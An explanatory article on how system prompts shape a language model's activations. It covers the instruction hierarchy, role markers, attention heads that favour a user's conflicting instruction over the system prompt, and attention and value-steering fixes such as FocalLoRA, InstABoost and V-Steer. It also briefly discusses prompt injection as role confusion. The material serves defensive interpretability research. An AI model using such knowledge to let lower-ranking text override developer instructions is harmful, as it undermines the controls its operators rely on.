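# How system prompts steer a language model's outputs from the inside

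## What a system prompt is and how it enters the model's computation

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer places at the start of a language model's input to govern the whole conversation. It may give the model a role, such as tutor or code reviewer, set a style, forbid certain subjects, or describe tools the model can call. The user usually never sees it. A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes every token with the same weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The system prompt doesn't change these weights. When the same model acts as a tutor in one conversation and a terse code reviewer in the next, the difference must therefore arise in its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each input.

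Researchers can study prompts from the outside by varying the words and recording the answers. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defends this method as behavioural science in its own right, but the method leaves some questions open. When a model disobeys its system prompt, at least two faults are possible: it may have mistaken which text was the system prompt, or it may have identified that text correctly but given it too little weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) points out that the output looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires examining the model's activations.

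### One sequence, divided by markers

A language model receives the separate messages of a chat as a single sequence of tokens. OpenAI (2025) published the format for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Suppose a developer writes "Always respond in riddles" and a user asks "What is the weather in Tokyo?" The developer's part of the sequence consists of a special token that opens the message (number 200006 in the vocabulary), the word "developer", a special token that marks the start of the content (200008), the instruction about riddles, and a special token that ends the message (200007). The user's question follows in the same format, with the word "user" in place of "developer". The input ends with another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

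In this format, a short message labelled "system" comes even earlier and contains the model's name and the date. The text that most people call the system prompt goes under "developer", but only the name differs. Under either label, the application always sets the role and the model never generates it, as OpenAI (2024) notes in its specification of model behaviour.

Developers rely on these labels to give some instructions authority over others. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed that system text should outrank user text, and that user text should outrank the output of tools, such as a retrieved web page. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the current version as a procedure. It starts with all possible responses and goes through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. Each role's instructions define a set of acceptable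 responses. If any of the remaining responses are in that set, the procedure keeps only those. If none are, it ignores that role's instructions. So if the developer demands riddles and the user asks for French, the model should respond with riddles in French. If the user demands plain prose instead, no response satisfies both, and the model should ignore the user's demand.

No component of a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, carries out this procedure. The model looks up each token's vector in a table, and Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, stress that trusted and untrusted text share that table. The word "ignore" gets the same vector in a system prompt as in a web page, and nothing in that vector records its source. The role markers are also tokens, and can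 affect the surrounding text only in the ways any other token can. Pant and colleagues use the shared table to prove that nothing inside a model built this way can guarantee perfect resistance to hostile text. The proof requires trusted and untrusted representations to overlap. The initial vectors clearly do, since instructions and data use the same words, but the overlap is an assumption for deeper layers, where the markers may already have influenced the vectors of other tokens.

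A model's architecture could mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to the vector of every data token, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer on. The paper compares this with standard models that had only delimiter tokens and a written explanation of which part was which. After the same fine-tuning, with no safety training, the rotation raised a score for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The rotation only marks each token's role, so the model still has to learn from examples how to treat instructions and data differently.

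In ordinary models, training has to supply both. Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across different roles and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking text were absent. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a second model kept writing new conflicting messages to target the current version of the model being trained. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

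A learned rule can fail on cases unlike its training examples. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored over 99% on conflicts between two levels of authority, but *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the later GPT-5.4 resolved only 39.4% of conflicts among many levels, and the best of thirteen models resolved 42.7%. Other differences between the tests may explain part of the drop. Still, a built-in comparison of ranks would work as well for ten levels as for two. Models also misjudge the roles themselves, which matters most for instructions hidden in web pages.

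### How the prompt reaches later tokens

Each token position in a transformer has a running vector. Every layer takes its input from these vectors, computes something, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named the running vector the residual stream and described it as a channel through which the layers communicate. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

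Each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which applies the same non-linear function at each position separately. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,152 heads in total.

Every head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position, using matrices fixed in training. To update the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it can attend to and scales the result by a constant, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to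 the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observed that which positions a head reads from, determined by the queries and keys, is separable from what it copies, determined by the values and the output matrix.

A mask restricts attention further by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so that each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, as the *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explain. Because the system prompt comes before the user's text, nothing the user types can alter the activations at the prompt's positions, and its keys and values stay the same for the rest of the conversation. A user who tries to override the prompt only adds further keys and values, which can draw attention weight away from the prompt's.

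Since MLPs work on one position at a time, the prompt can affect later tokens only through attention to its stored keys and values. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a precise version of this in *Sightline* and checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant. For small changes to an earlier token, the effect on a head's output at a later position is at most the attention weight on that token times a constant. If no chain of attention leads from a stretch of text to a later position, the text has no effect there. The proof does not extend to hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers that carry a running summary from token to token.

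The system prompt can also affect the answer indirectly, by changing the activations over the user's question. The answer can then pick up the change from the question without attending to the system prompt at all. Xu and colleagues studied inputs that ordinary programs insert into prompts, not system prompts in particular. They found that on Qwen3-8B, the direct route from the input to the answer carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input.

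### One head worked by hand

Suppose an attention head has value vectors with only two coordinates and attends to three tokens. One token is from the instruction and has a score of 2. The other two are from the user's message and each have a score of 0.

| Token | Score | *e* to the score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 | (0, 3) | (0, 2.36) |
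| User token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | (1, 0) | (0.11, 0) |
| User token | 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 | (1, 0) | (0.11, 0) |
| Total | | 9.39 | 1 | | (0.21, 2.36) |

Because of rounding, the entries do not add up exactly. The head's output is approximately (0.21, 2.36), which lies almost entirely in the instruction's direction. Pant and colleagues split a head's output in the same way, into a trusted part, here (0, 2.36), and an untrusted part, here (0.21, 0), but later layers receive only the sum.

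Without the instruction, the two user tokens get a weight of 0.5 each and the head writes (1, 0), so the instruction made a difference of (−0.79, 2.36). It contributed its own value vector and took weight away from the other tokens. For a single head, with the other tokens held fixed, this difference always equals the instruction's weight times the gap between its value vector and what the head would have written without it. Here that is 0.79 × [(0, 3) − (1, 0)].

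A large attention weight therefore doesn't guarantee that the instruction affects the head's output. If the instruction's value vector were (1, 0), like the others, the head would still put 79% of its attention on the instruction, but deleting the instruction would change nothing. A token with a small weight can also contribute a lot if its value vector is long. For example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as the full weight on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore argued for measuring the length of the weighted value vector instead of the weight alone. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) showed that in GPT-2, an early language model, tokens that got little attention could have much longer value vectors. Direction also matters, because value vectors that point the same way reinforce each other (*Contribution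 Weights*, 2026).

Xu and colleagues proved that attention weights alone do not establish whether a token affects the output. For any attention pattern, there are heads that have exactly that pattern but pass nothing on. Other heads give a token a weight near zero even though changing its content would flip the output, because the content helps set the attention score. This second case looks rare in practice. Each of 11,746 inputs that shaped Qwen3-8B's output had a weight of at least 0.01 in eleven or more heads.

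Attention to a system prompt is therefore more useful for finding candidate heads than for measuring how closely the model follows the prompt. Many heads also attend heavily to the first token of the input, whatever it is, and that token is at the start of the system prompt or just before it. Because attention weights sum to 1, the prompt's share can shrink as the conversation grows, which may help explain why its control fades.

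### The prompt-induced shift

The subtraction that worked for one head also works for the whole residual stream. Run the model on a text with the system prompt in front and record the activation *h* at some layer and token. Run it again on the same text without the prompt, and subtract:

prompt-induced shift = *h*(with prompt) − *h*(without prompt)

This gives one vector for each layer and each token of the shared text. The text has to be identical in both runs. If the model generated a different answer in each run, the activations would differ partly because of the different words. An experimenter can avoid this by measuring at the end of the user's message, before the model answers, or by feeding the model the same answer both times.

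A large shift at some layer is a reason to look there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for analysing and modifying models from the inside, lists such comparisons among the screening tools that need little compute, but warns that a later layer may cancel a large activation before it reaches the output. Almost any text placed in front of a message will also move the activations somewhat, so the raw shift mixes the effect of this instruction with the effect of having a prompt at all. Comparing against a neutral prompt of similar length helps to separate the two.

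### Probes, patches and steering vectors

A linear probe tests whether one can read a piece of information from a model's activations. The experimenter collects activation vectors with known labels and trains a simple classifier on them, without changing the model. The choice of examples matters because in real conversations, text with the user's marker also sounds like a user, so a probe for roles might learn to detect style instead. Ye and colleagues avoided this by wrapping identical passages of web text in five different role markers, so that the probe could distinguish the roles only by their markers.

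A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. As Zhang and colleagues write, "decodability is not causality." A direction in the residual stream may track the role perfectly even if no later layer responds to it. A failed probe proves even less, because the information may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot extract.

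Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular head's output. Researchers run the model once with the riddle instruction and once without it. They then repeat the run without the instruction, but replace one head's output with that head's output from the run with the instruction. If riddles become more likely, that output carries something that causes them. The reverse swap, from the run without the instruction into the run with it, tests whether the head is necessary. The two tests can disagree if another head does the same job, because patching in either head's output makes riddles more likely, but removing either one doesn't make them less likely.

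Zhang and colleagues call causal interventions of this kind the gold standard for locating a behaviour in a model. These interventions take a lot of compute, because each component needs its own run. A single pass over the heads of Qwen3-8B takes 1,152 runs for one prompt and one question. Patching may also put the model in a state that no real input produces, so some of the effects can be artefacts of the patch.

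A steering vector is a vector that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to produce a behaviour without prompting for it. One way to get such a vector is to average the change that a system prompt causes in the activations over many texts. If adding the vector makes an unprompted model answer in riddles, then that direction is sufficient to produce riddles at that layer and strength. The system prompt may not work through the same direction, since adding a large enough vector may produce the same output through a different mechanism. A better test of whether the prompt relies on the direction is to remove it from the activations while the prompt is in place. If the riddles stop and the rest of the model's behaviour stays intact, the prompt probably depended on that direction.

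Researchers can use these methods to study which attention heads attend to a particular prompt, what the prompt changes in the activations, and how much of that change a single vector can reproduce. They can compare the results with fine-tuning, which produces similar behaviour by changing the weights. They can also study what goes wrong inside the model when it stops following the system prompt after a long conversation or a hostile message, even though the prompt is still in the context.

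## A system prompt contradicted by the user: the attention heads that read instructions

Suppose a system prompt contains the sentence "Your entire response should be in English, no other language is allowed." The user asks for a blog post about a trip to Japan and adds the same sentence with "French" in place of "English". No response can satisfy both instructions, so under the instruction hierarchy the model should write in English. A short program can check which instruction the model followed.

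In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on this conflict and five others, about capital letters, word count, sentence count, and the presence and frequency of keywords. They combined each pair of instructions with 100 writing tasks and put each instruction in the system prompt in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts. They also wrote a longer, more natural version of each prompt. Given only one instruction, the models followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the user contradicted the system prompt, the share of responses that satisfied only the system prompt averaged between 9.6% (Qwen-7B) and 45.8% (GPT-4o-mini). Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's share on the short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, but Qwen-7B's only from 10.1% to 11.8%.

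Swapping the two instructions matters because models favour some outputs regardless of who asks for them. With both instructions in the user's message, all six models tended to write in lowercase rather than capitals and to write more sentences rather than fewer. A system prompt with a lowercase instruction may therefore seem to override the user's instruction when the model would have written in lowercase anyway.

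Geng and colleagues also replaced the roles with social cues. They put both instructions in the user's message and attributed one to a CEO and the other to an intern, for example, or one to a large majority of experts and the other to a minority. Among the responses that satisfied exactly one instruction, Qwen-7B followed the system prompt over the user in 14.4% of cases, but the majority over the minority in 65.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 47.5% and 77.8%. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because deference to majorities and experts is common in ordinary text, whereas the system and user roles are introduced only late in training.

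All six models date from 2024, and later ones such as GPT-5 do much better on conflicts this simple. Researchers have studied the mechanism mainly in Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, older open models in which the failure is common. Their findings may not hold for models with stronger hierarchy training.

### Focal heads

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) mapped the attention in a typical failure, where the model was about to begin its answer with the French word "Je". At the last position of the prompt, attention concentrated on the user's instruction instead of the system prompt, especially in the later layers.

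Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget the Enjoin*, looked for the individual attention heads that a conflict affects most. Their method, FocalLoRA, scores each head by how much its attention pattern differs between prompts with and without a conflict. They call the highest-scoring heads focal heads. A related paper by some of the same researchers, *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2025), defines a three-part score of this kind.

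For example, a head might put 0.8 of its attention on the system prompt and 0.2 on the user's message when the two agree, but 0.3 and 0.7 when they conflict. The first part of the score is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The second is one minus the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, which is 0.39 here and would be 0 if they pointed the same way. The third is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over both directions. Here it is 0.56. Wan and colleagues compute these values over the whole attention pattern, average them over many prompts, rescale each part to lie between 0 and 1, and take a weighted sum. They then keep a fixed percentage of the heads with the highest scores.

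The number of focal heads therefore depends on the researchers' cutoff. The example command in a public copy of the *Don't Forget the Enjoin* code (2026) sets it to 10, while Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. The heads' location is more informative. Wan and colleagues found that they cluster around layers 18 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 19 to 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They call these middle layers, although the Qwen layers are in the last third of the model.

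FocalLoRA then trains only the focal heads, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Shi and colleagues apply the correction only to the matrices that compute queries and keys, and their training objective rewards attention to the system prompt. On Llama-8B they trained 0.0188% of the parameters, or about 1.5 million, and report a 35.52% improvement in compliance with system instructions.

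FocalLoRA does not change the value matrices, so its gain must come from changing where the heads attend, not what they copy. This is good evidence that redirecting attention can make the model follow the system prompt again, but weaker evidence that the focal heads caused it to stop. The focal heads are selected based on how their attention changes, and some of that change is bound to occur because the conflicting prompt contains different words. Training the same number of other heads might also work.

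### What probes and attribution find before the first word

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) expanded the set of *Control Illusion* prompts to 120,000 and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Zeng then trained linear probes on these activations to predict whether the response would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither. The probes scored above 0.89 for every kind of conflict, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the improvement across layers came in the first ten or so.

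Zeng concludes that the model encodes its decision about the conflict early. The probes show that the outcome is predictable early, but every prompt in the dataset contained a conflict, so the probes were not tested on distinguishing conflict from agreement. They may also have relied on the content of the instructions. If a model nearly always follows the instruction to write more sentences, a probe that detects which role gave that instruction can predict the outcome even if the model has not yet resolved the conflict at that layer.

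Zeng also trained separate probes for system–user conflicts and for each type of social cue, then compared the directions they had learned. The probes for authority, expertise and majority opinion pointed in similar directions. The system–user probe had near-zero similarity to all of them, which Zeng interprets as a sign that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces (separate sets of directions). But two unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the low similarity shows only that the probes had little in common. The prompt format could be one reason, because the social prompts put both instructions in the user's message, while the others split them between two messages.

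A probe cannot show how the two instructions compete for the answer. For this, Zeng used logit attribution. A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each head, the direct contribution of an earlier token *t* to the logit of "Je" is

contribution = *a*<sub>t</sub> × (*W*<sub>O</sub>*v*<sub>t</sub>) · *r*

where *a*<sub>t</sub> is the attention weight on the token, *v*<sub>t</sub> its value vector, *W*<sub>O</sub> the head's output matrix, and *r* the vector that the last layer uses to score "Je". Adding up the contributions over all heads, layers and tokens of an instruction gives its total direct push towards the token the model is about to write. If one instruction has a positive total and the other a negative one, they push in opposite directions, and Zeng counts this as a detected conflict.

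| Conflict | Higher-ranking text contributes at least as much | Texts push in opposite directions | Higher-ranking text wins, among opposed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| System against user | 6.52% | 25.61% | 10.92% |
| Majority against minority | 71.01% | 16.42% | 71.74% |

On these figures, the model detects system–user conflicts more often than social ones, but consistently resolves only the social ones. The difference in resolution is large and agrees with the behaviour that Geng and colleagues recorded. The difference in detection is less certain, because the abstract of *Who is In Charge?* on the conference website gives 17% for system–user conflicts instead of 25.61%, which would put them almost level with the 16.42% for majority opinion. The method also considers only the first token of the answer, which usually determines whether the answer is in English or French but reveals little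 about whether it will run to 300 words.

### A steering experiment and its random control

Because the social cues worked much better than the roles, Zeng tried using activations from the social conflicts to strengthen the system prompt's influence. At layer 12, Zeng subtracted the average activation for system–user conflicts from the average for majority–minority conflicts. Zeng then added this steering vector at various strengths while the model processed new system–user conflicts, using a random vector of the same length as a control.

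The test question was "What is the capital of China?" In one version, the system prompt called for fewer than 5 words and the user called for more than 30. Strong steering shortened the answer, as the system prompt required. When the two demands were swapped, steering shortened the answer again, which now meant following the user. Zeng interprets this as evidence that the vector amplifies instruction following in general, whether the instruction comes from the system prompt or the user.

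The random vector makes this hard to accept. In the first version, it also shortened the answer substantially at some of the higher strengths, though at others the answer was slightly longer than normal. In the second version, the answer stayed at about one word, so it could not get shorter. According to the abstract, steering in random directions also raised compliance.

If a meaningless vector has much the same effect, the effect need not come from anything the model has learned about majorities, and it may not involve instructions either. Both versions of the test ended in shorter answers, so a disturbance that makes the model write "Beijing" and stop would look like obedience to whichever role had asked for brevity. The English–French conflict would be a better test, because a general disturbance might push the model towards English but should not also push it towards French when the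 two instructions are swapped.

### Boosting attention to the system prompt

A more direct intervention is to change the attention weights themselves. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a simple version called InstABoost. It works as follows:

1. Mark the tokens that belong to the instruction.
2. Let each head compute its attention weights as usual.
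3. Multiply the weights on the marked tokens by a constant greater than 1.
4. Divide all the weights by their new total, so that they sum to 1 again.
5. Compute the head's output with the new weights, continue through the remaining layers, and repeat the procedure for each new token.

Suppose a head puts 0.10 of its attention on the demand for English, 0.60 on the demand for French and 0.30 on everything else. Boosting the English instruction by a factor of 5 gives:

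| Text | Original weight | After multiplying | After dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (system prompt) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| French (user) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Other tokens | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

The fivefold boost raised the English instruction's weight only 3.6 times, and the French instruction still has a larger weight. Also multiplying the French instruction's weight by 0.25 would bring English to 0.53 and French to 0.16. Multiplying a weight by 5 before the division is equivalent to adding the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, to the token's score before the softmax. Split-softmax, a method for long conversations, also moves attention back to the system prompt.

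An earlier method, PASTA (2023), reweights attention only in selected heads. To choose them, researchers must test how well steering each head works on a set of examples, and Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. InstABoost skips the selection and boosts every head. On 15 tasks, it matched or outperformed ordinary prompting, other attention-steering methods, and methods that add vectors to the activations. The InstABoost paper reports that other attention-steering methods can make the model focus too much on the instruction and write worse, and that InstABoost had fewer of these problems.

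Most of these tasks involve following one instruction, which is easier than choosing between two that conflict. Zeng and colleagues tested attention steering on the *Control Illusion* conflicts, boosting attention to the system prompt's instruction and suppressing attention to the user's. The share of responses that followed the system prompt rose from under 18% to between 58% and 79%. Generation took 2.4 times as long, because the method has to edit the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations of attention never store.

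Their own method, V-Steer, multiplies the value vectors instead of changing attention. It scales those of the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's by 0.25. In the example above, the English instruction would count as if it had a weight of 0.35 and the French one 0.15, while every other token's contribution would stay the same. The edit happens only once, before the answer begins, so it barely slows the model. Compliance rose to between 70% and 92%.

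V-Steer edits only the heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system prompt's to the predicted first token. This selection made little difference to compliance. On the short prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, compliance was 83.5% when Zeng and colleagues edited the selected heads and 83.9% when they edited every head. Editing every head did raise the rate of degenerate, repetitive text from 0.02% to 0.29%. If editing every head produces about as much compliance, success with a chosen group of heads does not show that the group is special, and the same caution applies to the focal heads.

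The side effects grow when the edit covers more text. A cruder version boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message, including the task itself. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 8.5 percentage points. Milder suppression that kept three quarters of each user value vector reduced the loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%. Even precise edits lowered scores when the system prompt and user agreed. The average over nine categories fell by only 2.0 points, but the two safety categories fell by 8.6 and 7.5.

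In all of these methods, the experimenter marks which instruction has authority, and the model isn't taught to identify it. Zeng and colleagues showed this by reversing the procedure on social cues. When they suppressed the CEO's instruction and boosted the intern's, Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. A developer always knows where the system prompt is, so boosting it is practical. Suppressing only the conflicting part of a user's message requires finding that part first, for example with a text pattern or a second language model.

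Boosting also differs from wording the system prompt more firmly. When Zeng and colleagues added "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt, almost the same set of heads still favoured the user's instruction. This fits the tests by Geng and colleagues, where adding that sentence raised Llama-8B's score on the short prompts only slightly, from 6.8% to 10.8%.

### Why attention is not a measure of influence

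The boosting experiments show that attention to an instruction can affect the answer. But a head's output also depends on the value vectors, which V-Steer changed, so the text that receives the most attention doesn't necessarily have the most influence.

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, found that heads can attend to one name and write another. In one model with 7 billion parameters, 6% to 8% of the attention to the requested topic carried most of its causal effect. A head can attend to one name and write another because it copies what the residual stream holds at a position, and earlier layers may have put something other than the original word there. In the English–French case, a head could likewise attend strongly to the English instruction without contributing to an English answer.

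*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives another example, from a small transformer trained on a number-theory problem. Several of the model's heads concentrated on input positions 11 and 13. But patching the activations showed that position 31 had the largest effect on the output, even though it received almost no attention. Position 11 was not among the ten most important. The attention pattern correctly suggested that prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which ones.

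Language models show a milder form of the same mismatch. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) looked for heads through which a persuasive passage changes a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. It measured each head's effect by activation patching, and selected heads that had a large effect and attended heavily to the passage. At the answer options that the passage argued for, even these heads sent only 39.7% of their attention to the passage. The influential heads also attended to the options, the instructions and the chat-formatting tokens.

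The text a head attends to can also be the source of its influence on the output. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) studied a model that chooses among many similar codes, and found a head that attended to earlier mentions of a competing code. Blocking the head's attention to those mentions removed its entire effect on the choice in the median case, whereas blocking its attention to comparable mentions of other codes removed none of it.

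The same test would work for focal heads. Researchers could block one head's attention to the French instruction, then compare the result with blocking an equal amount of its attention to other words in the user's message. This would show whether the head helps the user's instruction override the system prompt.

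## A one-line instruction reduced to a vector: country to capital and 49 other tasks

The experiments on conflicting instructions show where a model reads an instruction, but not what form the instruction then takes inside the model. An instruction is easier to trace through the model when nothing contradicts it. Given "Map a country to its capital city" and then "Egypt", the model should answer "Cairo". The word "Egypt" alone doesn't indicate whether to give a capital, a currency or a language, so the activations just before the answer must carry some information about the task. Researchers can extract part of this information as a single vector. Adding that vector makes the model name capitals even when the prompt contains no instruction.

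### Task vectors and function vectors in 2023

The idea came from prompts that contain examples instead of instructions. A language model can infer a task from a few examples, so it continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the model condenses such examples into one vector. They took the residual stream at the last arrow in a middle layer and called it a task vector. To stop the vector from depending on the word "Corn", they computed it with a dummy word such as "Plum" in its place. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" alone and overwrote the activation at the arrow with the task vector. Over 18 tasks, this preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%.

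The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense but the inserted vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time. Hendel and colleagues also converted the country–capital vector into scores for each word in the model's vocabulary. The top ten included "capital", "cities" and "administrative", none of which had appeared in the prompt, along with the names of a few capitals.

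Hendel and colleagues borrowed the term "task vector" from other researchers, who had used it for the result of subtracting the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's. Here it always means a vector of activations.

At about the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that supply the task information. They selected a few heads by their causal effect on the answer and summed the heads' average outputs to get what they called a function vector. Ten heads were enough for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On six tasks, including country–capital, adding the vector while GPT-J processed a prompt without examples raised its accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave 9.5%. In the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the function vector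 raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. These percentages cover only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples.

The country–capital vector is the same for every country, so it cannot contain the answer. It must cause later layers to look up the capital of whichever country is in the prompt. This fits the finding that the vector worked best in the early-middle layers and had little effect near the end of the model, where too few layers remain to do the lookup.

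### From examples to an instruction

To find the important heads, Todd and colleagues compared good examples with examples whose answers they had shuffled. An instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, solved this by replacing the whole instruction with uninformative text. For country–capital, their procedure works as follows:

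1. Have a larger model write many versions of the instruction, such as "Provide the capital city for the given country". Keep the five that work best, and combine them with different countries to get 100 prompts that the model under study answers correctly.
2. Record the output *a*<sub>h</sub> of every attention head *h* at the last token of each prompt *p*, just before the answer. Average it over the 100 prompts:

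   *ā*<sub>h</sub> = (1/100) × Σ *a*<sub>h</sub>(*p*)

   The countries vary from prompt to prompt, so the average mostly keeps what the prompts have in common, which is the task.
3. Replace the instruction with uninformative text *u*, but keep the question about Egypt. The probability of "Cairo" drops.
4. Run this prompt again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 2. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer:

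   score(*h*) = P("Cairo" | *u*, with *a*<sub>h</sub> set to *ā*<sub>h</sub>) − P("Cairo" | *u*)

5. Average each head's scores over 25 such prompts per task and over all tasks, and select the 20 heads with the highest averages. Sum these heads' average outputs for country–capital to get the function vector:

   *v* = Σ *ā*<sub>h</sub> over the 20 selected heads

6. Give the model the question about Egypt with no instruction. After about a third of the layers (layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B), add *v* to the residual stream at the last token. The remaining layers then run as usual.

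Every task uses the same 20 heads, and only their average outputs differ. For example, the vector for plurals is the sum of those heads' average outputs when the instruction asks for a plural.

The choice of uninformative text in step 3 determines what the score measures. Davidson and colleagues used three kinds, each chosen so that the model found it about as probable as the real instruction. For "Country to capital city correlation", the replacements included a string of unrelated tokens ("ields Plug AD Allman"), a fragment of Wikipedia ("A major German defensive position") and an instruction for a different task ("English to German dictionary lookup"). The first two kinds contain no task, so heads that only register the presence of a task can score well. The third is itself an instruction, so it better isolates heads that specify which task to do. The final scores are averages over all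 three kinds.

Davidson and colleagues applied this procedure to 50 datasets and twelve Llama and OLMo models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks included translating a word, finding the alphabetically first item in a list and naming the company behind a product. When the prompt contained no instruction, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Written instructions did considerably better, with the five best versions averaging 83% accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter post-trained Llama model and 85% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Adding one vector at one layer therefore reproduces much, but not all, of the effect of a one-line instruction.

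These instructions came at the top of a plain prompt, with no system message or competing request. The results concern how a model represents an instruction. The experiments did not test whether it gives the developer's instructions priority.

### Different heads for instructions and examples

Davidson and colleagues used the same procedure to select 20 heads for instructions and 20 for examples. The two sets shared only 7 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. They would probably overlap much more if the models turned both kinds of prompt into the same internal description of the task.

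That overlap is small but far above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe the two mechanisms as partly overlapping.

They also tested each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the right answer per head, in percentage points, for the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

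| Heads selected with | Tested with examples | Tested with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 1.47 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | 0.37 | 0.67 |

No single head contributes much, and the instruction heads contribute less than the example heads do when the prompt gives examples. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model spreads its processing of instructions over more heads than its processing of examples.

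They also find that the instruction heads help more with examples (0.37) than the example heads help with instructions (0.19). The same holds in the other three models they examined closely. They argue that instruction following uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, while the main heads for learning from examples are less useful for instructions. This would fit the fact that models can learn from examples before any instruction tuning.

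The asymmetry depends on comparing absolute scores, though. Scores are higher overall with examples, so it also makes sense to compare each set with the best heads for that kind of prompt. On that measure, the instruction heads achieve 25% of the best heads' score with examples, and the example heads achieve 28% with instructions. In the other three models, the example heads do clearly better, achieving 33% to 50% while the instruction heads achieve 16% to 23%. So the scores alone do not establish which set is more general.

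A second test supports the original claim better. Davidson and colleagues built mixed function vectors by choosing heads using one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. Vectors that combined instruction heads with outputs from example prompts usually lost less accuracy than the reverse combination, except for the base models in one of the two evaluations. With unrelated heads or the lowest-scoring ones, accuracy fell to or below the level without any vector.

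### Two vectors, or one vector twice

In most models, adding the instruction and example vectors together worked better than adding either one alone, even though Davidson and colleagues extracted them separately and added them at the same layer. This looks like good evidence that instructions and examples give the model different, complementary information.

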